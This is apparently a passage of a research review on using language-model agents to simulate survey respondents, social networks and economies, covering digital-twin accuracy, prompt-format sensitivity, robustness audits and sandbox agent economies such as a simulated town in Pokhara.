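Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders could not tell to what extent the interviews already contained the answers to the survey. For their "mega-study" at Columbia University, they invited people who had answered the 500 questions to take part in 19 new preregistered studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. In all, 1,784 people took part, and their twins answered the same questions.

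Peng and colleagues scored the twins in two ways. Accuracy is

1 − (average distance between a person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one of six possible steps, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Correlation, computed separately for each outcome, measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

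| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The long record improved accuracy so little over 14 demographic facts that the difference could be due to chance. It did raise the correlation, but only to about the level of the correlation between people's height and their intelligence. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, and the abstract, which The Living Library reposted, gives the same average correlation of 0.20 and the same five distortions:

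- Insufficient individuation. The twins were too alike, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping. The full twins' answers were closer to those of twins with only demographic facts than to those of the actual people.
- Representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Ideological bias. Twins trusted both people and technology more than their human counterparts did.
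- Hyper-rationality. Twins knew too many correct answers and made fewer of the usual errors of judgement.

The evidence for the first two distortions is a little weaker than it looks, because people's answers are partly random. Even ideal predictions would vary less than the answers, and two sets of predictions could easily be closer to each other than to the answers. Still, simulating a public requires the variety that the twins lack.

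Ideological bias may matter most for research on AI. The twins' answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than people's answers were, and they rated online ad targeting as less intrusive. A simulation of how workers respond to automated management would therefore probably start with simulated workers who object to it less than real workers do.

Hyper-rationality also makes the twins harder to validate. People tend to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data described the famous one. Reproducing classic experiments is therefore poor evidence that a simulation will work in a new situation.

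### Accuracy without telling people apart

Suppose 80 of 100 people answer yes to a question and 20 answer no. The table compares three ways of predicting their answers.

| Prediction | Share predicted to say yes | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes for everyone | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| No for 20 people picked at random | 80% | about 68% | about 0 |
| No for 14 of the real noes and 16 of the real yeses | 70% | 78% | 0.44 |

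Answering yes for everyone gives the highest accuracy but does not distinguish between people. The correlation is strictly undefined when every prediction is the same, but researchers often count it as 0. The second method reproduces the overall split but mispredicts individuals' answers. The third provides useful information about individuals but is less accurate than the first.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) use this distinction to explain why studies of digital twins seem to disagree. They compared twins with a baseline that predicts each person will give the average of other people's answers to the same question. They then subtracted the average from both the people's and the twins' answers, and calculated how much of the remaining variation among people the twins explained.

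| Dataset | Accuracy of language model | Accuracy of average answer | Variation among people that the model explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia mega-study | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Earlier survey of the same group | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| American election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| Experiments not used in training | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The average answer was more accurate than the twins in all four datasets. In the earlier survey, the average answer was 92.6% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, while the twins were 89.0% as accurate. A relative score like the 85% from 2024 can therefore seem impressive even if a simulation captures very little about individuals.

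The 2024 study also reported a much higher correlation than the mega-study, but Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 study calculated its correlation across questions for each person. If nearly everyone likes holidays more than dental appointments, a twin that reproduces only this shared preference will get a high correlation for nearly everyone.

People's inconsistency explains only part of the twins' failure. In the earlier survey, people answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variation around the average answer was stable between the two occasions, which is the most any predictor could explain. The twins explained 5.28% of the variation, about 9% of that maximum, so most of the variation they missed was stable.

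Most of the stable variation is specific to particular questions. For example, someone may trust AI more than most people do with a tax return, but less with a child's homework. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

The baseline has an advantage because it averages other people's answers to the same question. It can't be used if nobody has yet asked people how they would respond to some future AI system, but a twin can still answer. Twins can therefore be useful, even though the comparison shows that a high accuracy score proves little.

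### When a richer description helps

Park and colleagues have since revised their study, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removing 27 survey questions that overlapped with interview questions. Predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, and twins built from demographics were only slightly better, at 60.4%. Twins built from interviews reached 69.4%, and adding people's other survey answers raised their accuracy to 72.8%. The participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers.

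These twins tell people apart, unlike a baseline that gives everyone the same answer. One likely reason is that the descriptions were relevant to the questions. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Similarly, Ahn and colleagues' twins captured far more of people's individual views on ten policy questions than on 29 questions about other topics.

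Choices with real money were harder to predict. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the twins with the most detailed descriptions had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues attribute this to the twins' hyper-rationality, which the interviews and surveys did not reduce.

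Simulations of AI's effects also need to predict how people change their minds. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, who interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and housing. The best model inferred people's current beliefs with 77.6% accuracy but predicted their answers in new situations with only 68.6% accuracy. People's own consistency was 85.7%. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether someone's view would change only 49% of the time, though when it predicted a change, it usually got the direction right.

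Training a model on human answers can help, but mainly with questions like those in the training data. In one collection of experiments, a model trained this way explained 7.57% of the variation among people in the studies used for training. In new studies it explained 0.73%, less than the 1.77% explained by a model without this training. Training also made the Columbia twins' answers almost as varied as people's, but made the twins worse at predicting which person would give which answer.

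### Averages and treatment effects

Defenders of simulation can reply that social scientists often care about groups rather than individuals. In a 2025 position paper, Anthis and colleagues called simulations with language models a promising research method. Some of the best evidence for that view comes from treatment effects, which are differences in average response between people who receive a message or policy and people who don't.

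In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. The version published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so memory of the results can't fully explain it. It was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of expert forecasters.

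Twins can predict treatment effects well even when they get the averages wrong, because an error that affects the treated and control groups equally cancels out. Suppose 50% of real people would accept an AI doctor, but 60% of twins would. One reassuring message raises acceptance to 55% among real people and 70% among twins, and another raises it to 52% and 64%. The twins' figures are all too high, and their effects are twice as large as the real ones, but they correctly show which message works better.

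Real simulations also exaggerate effects. In five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with people and twins, the predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, but even the best-informed twins overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. The sample size an experiment needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a researcher who relied on an estimate 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. Five experiments are also too few to show that this correlation would hold in others.

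The evidence on averages is mixed. In the mega-study, the twins' average answer differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from asking only ten people. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) reports that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Morris, Leff and Enns wrote for Verasight, a polling firm with a commercial interest in human respondents. But *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, also found that twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

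### Which uses need only averages

A researcher choosing which of ten messages to test on real people needs only a roughly correct ranking of the messages by average effect. Simulations also seem suitable for trying out a questionnaire or finding published results worth retesting. Someone estimating average support for a policy needs the average itself to be accurate, so they should check the simulation against at least some human answers.

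Other uses depend on how answers are distributed. Suppose average trust in AI medical advice is 60 out of 100, and people refuse the advice if their trust is below 50. Nobody refuses if everyone's trust is 60, but 40% refuse if 60% of people are at 100 and the rest are at 0, even though the average is the same. Twins whose answers vary too little could therefore get the average exactly right and still badly underestimate refusal.

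The twins' views also followed political ideology more closely than people's did. Across survey questions, the average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for people, 0.57 for demographic twins and 0.38 for the best-informed twins. A simulated electorate would therefore tend to divide over AI more along ideological lines than a real one, and this could change which coalitions form to regulate AI.

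To predict which people will strike, vote or give up their jobs, a model must be accurate about individuals, and researchers rarely test for this. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only averages, 11 checked the range of answers and six compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions. None of the six tested whether its simulated people predicted those answers better than the average answer did. Errors about individuals may matter more once simulated people influence one another, because a few early refusals can change what everyone else does.

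## Whether simulated societies reproduce collective behaviour

A simulation of a strike, a bank run or a protest has to reproduce how the crowd behaves, and simulating each individual accurately does not guarantee that. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why with a 1978 model. In one example, 100 people might riot, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

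If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still starts rioting, but nobody follows because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters.

A simulation that got 99 of these thresholds right and the remaining one wrong by 1 would score 99.99% on the accuracy measure from the Columbia study of digital twins. Real crowds may rarely be so finely balanced, but researchers seldom know people's thresholds, so they can't tell which crowds are.

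Too little variation among the simulated people is an even more serious fault. Suppose each simulated person's threshold is only half as far from the average of 49.5 as the real person's is. The average is still right, but the lowest threshold is now about 25, so nobody starts a riot in the simulation, although all 100 real people would riot. The Columbia twins' answers varied less than real people's on almost every outcome.

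Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, describe large language models (LLMs) as acting like an "average persona". They attribute this to training, which rewards models for predicting common answers and so discourages rare ones. In one game, players guess a number and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's common answers, such as 33 and 50, were also common among people, but it gave less popular answers much less often than people did.

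Some collective outcomes need little variation among individuals. In Schelling's model of segregation, neighbourhoods separate even though every household follows the same rule. Variation matters more for tipping points like the riot. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies and judged that nine addressed questions that depend heavily on variation. Only four of those nine checked both the average and the variation. Of the full 21, nine checked variation, and seven of these found less of it than among people.

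### When the format of a prompt changes the outcome

A simulation's result should not depend on details that have no counterpart in real life. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested one such detail with a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a model. In each of ten rounds, both players earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they betrayed each other. If only one betrayed, that player earned 5 points and the cooperator earned nothing.

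Ye and colleagues gave language-model players the same character in every prompt, someone strategic who wants to earn as much as possible, but described that character in a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. They ran each version 30 times. Changing the format shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, about 77 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

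The same team reported a fuller analysis in October in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). In it, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph format and 23.0% with the list format. For DeepSeek, the largest gap between any two formats was 7.7 percentage points, more than in the first paper but about a tenth of GPT-5.2's.

GPT-5.2 agents nearly always cooperated when their character was described in a paragraph, but usually betrayed their partners when it was described in a list. A researcher's conclusion would therefore have depended on which format they happened to use, even though the format reflects nothing about a real person's character. Choices like these may help explain why published studies disagree. Wu and colleagues describe one study in which language models forgave partners who betrayed them up to 30% of the time,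 and another in which a model never cooperated again after a betrayal. The studies also differed in other ways, including the models they used.

Interaction can make a small effect much larger. Suppose an agent always copies its partner's last move, and a change of format makes it open with betrayal instead of cooperation. In a ten-round game against a program that always cooperates, the change reduces the agent's cooperative moves from ten to nine. When two such agents play each other, each one's cooperative moves fall from ten to zero, because each keeps copying the other's betrayal.

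Ye and colleagues found that switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points when it played against four simple programs, and by 75.2 points when it played against a copy of itself. Playing against a copy also enlarged the effect in Claude and Gemini but reduced it in DeepSeek, so researchers can't infer how sensitive a group is to such a change from a test of one agent.

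When agents stand in for people, their sensitivity to how instructions are formatted is an error. It is a useful finding when researchers are studying AI agents themselves, because companies will presumably write their agents' instructions in many formats.

A second experiment simulated a social network of 100 agents, each with a short biography and a fixed view on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. In each of 15 rounds, active agents read their neighbours' recent posts and chose whether to post, repost, reply or stay silent. The experiment tested whether an echo chamber would form, in which agents interact mostly with others on their own side.

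Some features that should have affected the results did affect them. When GPT-5.2 agents started with slightly more links to like-minded neighbours, the share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 46% to 54%. In a separate comparison, that share was 69% when opponents of regulation held the best-connected positions and 76% when supporters did.

When their biographies were written in prose instead of bullet points, GPT-5.2 agents took the same kind of action 99.7% of the time but chose the same target only 55.1% of the time, and the network became less divided. The change in division was not statistically significant for Claude or DeepSeek.

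The two papers report different results about which other features affect GPT-5.2. In the first, showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while making them active more often had no significant effect. The October paper reports the opposite. The papers used different statistical tests, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the estimated effect of the longer feed also fell from 0.030 to 0.001 on a measure of division that runs from −1 to 1. Both kept the agents' views fixed, so their results show who interacts with whom, but not whether anyone changes their mind.

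### Auditing a simulation

Ye and colleagues want researchers to audit their simulations before drawing conclusions from them. Their scheme, called TRAILS, lists eight features of a simulation's design, such as the model, the agents' memory and the network. It also lists five features of how the prompt presents that design, such as its format and the order of its instructions. The audit has five steps:

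1. State the claim.
2. Decide which features ought to affect it and which should not.
3. Before seeing any results, choose what to vary and how much change would overturn the claim.
4. Report the size of every effect.
5. Limit the claim to the conditions in which it held.

By this standard, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents settle into stable cooperation fails, because the result depends on the prompt's format. The claim that an echo chamber forms holds only for some networks.

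With language-model agents, testing every combination of these features would take too much compute. Changing one feature at a time takes much less, but could miss effects that appear only when several features change together. Ye and colleagues do not expect complete audits, and suggest starting with the features most closely connected to the claim.

Passing an audit does not make a simulation realistic. DeepSeek's steadier choices are no evidence that it behaves more like a person. Simulated runs can also agree with one another and all be wrong. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, warn that training makes language models agreeable, so a simulated group may drift into a consensus that real people would not reach. Ordinary checks for instability would miss this. They propose tracking how much variation the group has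 lost:

loss = 1 − (variance of views now) / (variance of views at the start)

If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 0.75 of the original variance. Human groups sometimes converge too, so this figure is hard to interpret without comparing it with the loss in a human group.

### How researchers have checked their simulations

Most early studies did much less than this. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interacted as people. Validation was mainly subjective in 22 of them, and entirely subjective in 15. Fourteen relied at least partly on judgments by experts, paid online workers or other language models. Most studies ran their simulation only once.

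Larooij and Törnberg's "subjective" category includes both judging whether agents seem believable and noticing that a simulation resembles a well-known social pattern, such as an echo chamber. Such a resemblance is slightly better evidence than believability, but the models were trained on text about echo chambers, and many different processes could produce one.

Even studies that compared their simulations with data often compared the wrong features. To learn how a platform's ranking algorithm affects its users, for example, researchers need to check that simulated users react to one another when and how real users do. Showing that the simulated posts read like real ones helps little, unless the algorithm ranks posts by their wording. A simulation called OASIS came closer to checking users' reactions by testing whether agents follow the first like or dislike on a comment. The agents followed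 it more strongly than people do.

Larooij and Törnberg say that none of the 35 studies did the sensitivity analysis needed to judge its reliability. Wu and colleagues found at least some sensitivity analysis in 20 of their 21 studies. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Wu and colleagues chose studies from leading conferences and highly cited work, and they counted partial checks. Nine of their studies had done only partial checks.

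In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) suggest that when researchers report a finding from a simulation, they also report how well its agents imitate real users. They trained a small model on posts from X. On a scale from 0 to 1, training raised the overlap in wording between simulated and real replies from 0.019 to 0.239 in English, but only from 0.005 to 0.021 in German. A simulation that is fairly realistic in one setting may therefore be much less realistic in another.

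### Why realism can make a model explain less

A simulation could pass all these tests and still explain little. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) argue this in *Too Human to Model* using the Bass model, a standard account since 1969 of how new products spread. They worked through the decisions a researcher would face when rebuilding the model with language-model agents, but did not run a simulation.

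In the Bass model, the share of the population that adopts a product in a given year is

f = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

where F is the share that already has it, p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other people. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.15, 1% of people adopt at the start. Once half of them have the product, new adoption reaches 4.25% a year, because there are more owners to spread the word. It then slows as fewer people are left to persuade. To find out what word of mouth contributes, a researcher changes q and runs the model again.

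In the rebuilt version, 100 agents talk to one another about the product. They include an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. Zeng and colleagues find a difficulty at every stage:

- One step in the Bass model often represents a year, but a conversation takes minutes. Either one chat has to stand for a year of contact, or the computer has to generate a year of talk.
- Real people mention a purchase in between gossip and the weather. If the agents do this, most of the output is irrelevant. If the prompt keeps them on the subject, they no longer talk naturally.
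- The prompt could tell agents to adopt the product once enough of their friends have it, but then the conversations serve no purpose.
- Stony has to remain cautious for years and yet be able to change his mind for good reasons.
- The simulation produces an adoption curve and a mass of dialogue, but has no equivalent of q to adjust.

Each compromise makes the agents less lifelike but still leaves the model too complex to understand. Larooij and Törnberg have a similar concern. Schelling's model is useful because anyone can follow how one household's move leads to the next, which isn't possible with a language model's decisions.

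Zeng and colleagues overstate the last difficulty. A researcher could measure how much word of mouth mattered in the simulation by removing the advertisements, giving each agent twice as many friends, or estimating p and q from the agents' choices. This would not show what in the conversations persuaded Stony, and the reasons an agent gives may not be what caused its choice. Nobody built the model, so we also don't know how much these problems would matter in practice.

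### The case for simulated societies

Defenders can accept most of these criticisms and still find the simulations useful, because written rules work badly when the content of a message matters. To simulate with such rules how a rumour about AI and jobs spreads, a modeller would have to decide in advance how each kind of person responds to each version of the rumour. A language-model agent can read the rumour, reply to it and pass on a different version.

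Starlings in a flock respond only to their neighbours, whereas people name the patterns they see in society and then react to them. Simple rules have never represented this well, and Larooij and Törnberg think that doing so may be the real contribution of simulated societies.

Wu and colleagues cite supporters who say simulations avoid the cost and practical difficulty of studying people and let researchers test interventions where mistakes would have serious consequences. Supporters also point to an experiment in which groups of language models developed shared conventions and collective biases without central direction. Wu and colleagues reply that those conventions might reflect patterns in the training data rather than how human societies form conventions.

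Simulations can also help researchers test a study's design. Researchers planning a mock negotiation about AI and jobs could simulate it before recruiting people, and might find that the instructions are unclear or that one party can block every agreement. Zeng and colleagues recommend language-model agents for mock trials, negotiations and training, where the wording matters and conversations last as long as they would in real life. They rate the agents as strong at helping groups of people learn together, mixed at prediction and weak at explanation.

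A hypothesis needs less support than a conclusion because researchers still have to test it. But simulations produce hypotheses with little effort, and if most of these are artifacts of the prompt's format, researchers will waste a lot of time testing them on people.

### What each kind of claim requires

Ye et al. and Taillandier et al. therefore both ask for stronger evidence when claims are more ambitious. The table combines their conditions and adds invented examples.

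| Use or claim | Example | Proposed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching and role play | Officials rehearse their response to mass layoffs | Believable behaviour and safeguards against invented facts |
| Exploration | Anger about AI might spread faster at work than online | The same pattern with other random seeds, wordings and models, and a way for real data to disprove it |
| Mechanism | Anger spreads because workers see colleagues lose their jobs | A wider audit covering agents, memory, interaction, surroundings and measurement, and a better explanation than a simpler model gives |
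| Policy | Longer notice periods would reduce the anger | The strictest audit |
| Exact forecast | 12% of workers will strike | None, because current methods cannot support it |

Taillandier and colleagues describe a way to compare a simulation with a simpler model, in which a program replaces each language-model agent. The program makes each choice as often as the agent did but ignores everyone else. If the agents strike 30% of the time, the programs strike at random 30% of the time. If the crowd behaves the same way in both versions, the agents' conversations don't help explain that behaviour.

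They also want researchers who make claims about mechanisms to use language models only for certain decisions inside an ordinary agent-based model. Explicit rules would handle the rest, for instance by recording each agent's money and blocking purchases it can't afford. This prevents errors like those in one simulated world, where agents claimed to own resources they did not have. But Taillandier and colleagues warn of "physics washing", in which a carefully built environment makes untested behaviour look scientific.

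The environment also has to represent how a policy works. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) argues that voting rules, ranking systems and enforcement can determine the outcome even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose a government checks more companies for illegal layoffs. If the agents can only talk, researchers have to describe the change in the prompt and rely on the agents to react sensibly. A better simulation would raise the companies' chance of being caught.

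Wu and colleagues add that if the simulated average is right but the agents vary too little, researchers should claim only broad patterns, such as that opinion divides into two camps, and not the size of each camp. If the average is also wrong, the simulation may be no guide to real people at all.

The proposals differ most over whether simulations can support claims about policy. Ye and colleagues would allow such claims after a sufficiently strict audit, but say that applying any result to people also requires evidence from outside the simulation. Taillandier and colleagues think language models cannot precisely estimate a policy's impact on their own. Their view seems right about the size of an effect, because a robustness audit only compares a simulation with other versions of itself. Digital twins exaggerated the effects of experiments almost fivefold even without interacting, and interaction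 could increase or reduce that error. A simulation might still help a government choose which of several policies to pilot first.

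## What whole simulated economies and sandbox economies can test

Gradual disempowerment would work partly through the links between wages, household spending and taxes, and a test of a single market leaves out most of these links. To study them, researchers need an economy in which wages, prices and spending can all affect one another. They can simulate such an economy or watch AI agents trade in the real one.

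### Designed or emergent, sealed or open

The Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes economies of AI agents by their origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody designed it, and emergent if it grew out of many separate decisions to use agents. Permeability is how much the agent economy and the human economy outside it affect each other. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

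| | Sealed off from the human economy | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A laboratory simulation with play money | A licensed exchange where agents bid for electricity with their owners' money |
| Emergent | Agents in an online game trade items that nobody outside the game will buy | Many companies release shopping agents onto the web |

Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and probably open agent economy to emerge by accident unless people intervene. If it were completely open, AI agents would simply take part in the existing economy. People can make it less open, but only by acting together. If one bank refuses to handle agents' payments but its rivals accept them, the agents' money still reaches everyone else.

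The paper calls all these systems "sandbox economies", a term that covers two different uses. Researchers run agents in an experimental sandbox, disturb them and start again. Regulators or companies might use a sandbox to contain agents that do real work. For example, agents could book hotel rooms with a special currency that their owners can exchange for only a limited number of dollars a day. A crash in the agents' economy would then reach the dollar economy slowly.

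A sealed sandbox can be useful for experiments, although Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". Their claim is true of working agents, which have to do things like book real rooms for travellers, but they also suggest that high-risk sectors may need to test agents in a sealed sandbox first. Success in experiments is little evidence that a sandbox will succeed with working agents, or the reverse, because an experiment has to be repeatable, while a boundary around working agents has to hold when people can make money by getting round it.

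### What researchers gain and lose by opening the economy

Researchers can use a sealed economy to test a rule that halts trading for an hour whenever prices fall by 10%. They can crash the market 50 times with the rule and 50 times without it, without anyone losing real money. But no humans own the assets in this market, so the test can't show whether human owners would hear about the rule and sell early to avoid being unable to sell during a halt.

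If the agents trade with real money, the experiment includes their owners' reactions, which are missing from a closed simulation. But researchers then have only one market instead of many copies, each crash costs people money, and those people behave differently the next time. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that something like the 2010 flash crash could spread from an open agent economy to the human one.

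Researchers can let the outside world affect a sandbox economy without letting the sandbox affect the outside world. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI traders that mostly had imaginary accounts of $10,000 but saw live market prices, so their mistakes lost nobody any money. But the software filled their imaginary orders at the current price, so the agents' own trades never moved the market. Such a system can't show what happens when thousands of agents sell at once.

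Another option is to open the economy in stages. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's plans for EVE Online, a space game whose players have run a shared economy since 2003. The research starts with an offline copy that has no live players, then moves to a related game, EVE Frontier, to study how people and agents can coexist. DeepMind would consider adding agents to the main game only once their abilities are mature.

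The published plan is mostly about abilities such as memory and long-term planning, but the offline copy could also help with validation. If the game's records are detailed enough, researchers could restore the economy to the day before an old rule change, let agents play on, and compare the results with what human players did.

### A simulated town in Nepal

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) built a sealed economy based on the lakeside district of Pokhara. One hundred language-model agents lived among 762 businesses placed at their real locations. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned a business and could set its prices and wages.

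Money entered the town only from simulated tourists and a government account, and the software recorded every payment. An hourly check of the town's money against the agents' balances found no discrepancy in any of the 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks.

Regmi and colleagues varied the arrival of tourists from one every two hours to six an hour, a twelvefold difference.

| Outcome after two weeks | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
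|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any trade | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

More businesses traded and each took in more, which together account for the whole rise in revenue (1.50 × 3.07 ≈ 4.6). Wages hardly changed, so their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%.

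The town's design probably explains much of this result, which looks like a small version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, an economy that grows while workers get almost none of the gain. Only some of the 100 agents owned a business, so most of the 762 businesses had no owner who could raise a price or a wage, unless a few agents owned a great many. A real restaurant with three times the customers might also hire more staff, but the town's businesses had only a fixed population to hire from.

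Workers also had little chance to organise. About 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mainly because the software limited the number of conversations. Real restaurants seldom change their menus or wages within two weeks.

Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus were partly fixed by design and that agents rarely used the power they had. Agents changed prices about 18 times per run in some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues suggest testing whether wages rise when owners are reminded that they can raise them when business is good. If wages did rise, the original result would mostly reflect the lack of a reminder in the prompt. They have not yet run this test.

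In a second experiment, the government account gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each after the first day, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth. Thirteen days later, the recipients still had 96.7% of the money. By a separate measure, they had spent 200 rupees more than the other agents, or 4% of the grant. Regmi and colleagues compare this 3–4% with the 20–50% of a windfall that human households typically spend.

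Interference hardly affects the comparison between recipients and other agents, because the recipients passed on so little of the money. The comparison with people is less reliable. One human study that Regmi and colleagues cite, on the 2001 American tax rebates, measured spending over about three months. The agents also seem to have had little to buy except food, and people don't usually spend half of any extra money on more meals.

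### Longer runs and a different model

The agents' wealth ranks change slowly, so a two-week run makes them look almost fixed. The correlation between ranks at the start and at the end, where 1 would mean that no agent changed places, was 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26.

Some fall is unsurprising, since small differences in luck add up in almost any economy. Inequality is more informative because it changed direction. Regmi and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and 1 if one person has everything. In the longest run, it rose slightly during the first two weeks, then fell until about week 10 and levelled off near 0.64. A researcher who stopped after two weeks could have concluded that inequality was growing. The study had only four 12-week runs and one 26-week run, so the later figures are uncertain.

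Replacing the agents' language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured. They paired nine runs using Qwen3.8-27B with nine otherwise identical runs using gpt-oss-20b. With gpt-oss, median wealth was 22.9% lower, and the share of agents who moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution was 62.4% higher. The direction of each change was the same in all nine pairs. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of this for any one outcome would be 2/2⁹, or about 0.4%.

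The gpt-oss agents may have ended up poorer partly because they used the software badly, rather than because of poor economic judgement. Their economic actions, such as purchases, failed more than twice as often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but with six pairs of runs, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Whether the agents stand for people or for AI

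If the agents stand for the people of Pokhara, these results mostly count against the simulation. The agents keep nearly all of a windfall, and their economy changes when researchers switch to another company's model, even though the residents it represents haven't changed. We can therefore learn very little from the simulated town about how more tourists would affect Nepalese wages. Pokhara has busy and quiet seasons, so researchers could compare the simulated change in wages between them with the real one.

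If the agents represent AI, then how their behavior depends on the underlying model is itself a finding, because companies will use different models and the choice could affect who gains from trade. It would also be useful to know if an agent leaves prices alone when demand soars. But the agents in Pokhara were playing residents who work and eat, while a company's agent has an owner, a budget and instructions. The vending-machine agents in Andon Labs' tests had to make money, and they changed their prices readily. The Pokhara agents may therefore have been passive because of the role they were playing.

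A better test of an AI economy would give each agent a human owner, who could be simulated at first, and instructions like those a company would write. It could then replace human workers with agents a few at a time and track how much income still reached the owners and the remaining workers. The Pokhara runs didn't replace any workers with agents, so the falling wage share in those runs is not evidence about automation.

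### Other simulated economies

EconAgent, an earlier simulator from 2024, also used language models as households. *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that EconAgent's households made only two decisions: how much to work and what share of their money to spend. SimCity adds firms that set prices and hire, and markets for labour, loans and more than ten kinds of goods. A typical run covers 180 simulated months, much longer than the runs in Pokhara.

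Feng and colleagues checked SimCity for six well-known economic patterns and found all of them. One is Engel's law, that richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food. However, the simulator requires each household to spend a minimum amount on essential goods, which produces much of this pattern. Even without a language model, if every household must spend $300 on food and adds a tenth of its remaining income, a household with $1,000 spends 37% of its income on food and one with $3,000 spends 19%.

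The models' training data also describes these patterns, so reproducing them is weak evidence, especially about whether they would persist in an economy run by AI.

*AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes simulations like these easier to run. A user describes an idea, and an AI assistant finds related research, proposes a hypothesis and tests it in a simulator called AgentEconomy. The simulated households have profiles from an American survey. A representative session takes about 20 minutes but includes only five households.

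In one example, a user asked whether government support for innovation would increase household consumption. In the simulation, income rose by 27.9% and consumption by 4.3%. If the households had been spending no more than they earned, they spent at most about 15% of the extra income (4.3/27.9). This rough calculation suggests that the reluctance to spend may not be unique to Pokhara. Chen and colleagues do not claim to have discovered anything about real economies. Their main evaluation rated the quality of the assistant's hypotheses, not whether the simulator's answers were right.

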